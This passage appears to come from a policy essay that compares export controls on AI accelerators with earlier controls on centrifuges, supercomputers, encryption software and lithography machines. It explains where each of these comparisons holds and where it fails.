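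People can easily pick an example that suits their view of controls, such as encryption if they think controls always fail or lithography if they think controls work. Each of these comparisons with AI hardware fails in a different respect.

The comparison between AI chips and centrifuges fails because inspectors can't measure their use in the same way. They can check the uranium that enters an enrichment plant against what leaves it, but training a model on a chip leaves no material to measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's authority also rests on a treaty in which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and no comparable treaty limits AI training.

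The weak point of controls on supercomputers is the supply of parts. C-DAC could get around the controls on Cray by combining standard processors it was free to buy. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can try the same approach with weaker ones, but the United States restricts many of those too, and connecting large numbers of them is difficult. Still, the 900-million limit expired quickly, which shows the risk of fixed thresholds, since chips that count as advanced today may be ordinary in a few years.

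Controls on encryption software are a poor guide to controls on AI chips, because anyone can easily copy a program, while each chip has to be manufactured. They are a much better guide to controls on AI systems with published weights, which people can copy just as easily.

Lithography controls are the closest precedent for controlling the production of accelerators, but a poor one for tracking them. ASML sells a small number of very large machines to a handful of companies. Nvidia and Google's suppliers make millions of accelerators a year, each small enough to carry by hand, and a buyer can resell them or rent them out over the internet. It is also not yet clear how well the lithography controls will work. If the Shenzhen team succeeds, the controls will have delayed China by some years, as the supercomputer controls delayed India, but not stopped it.
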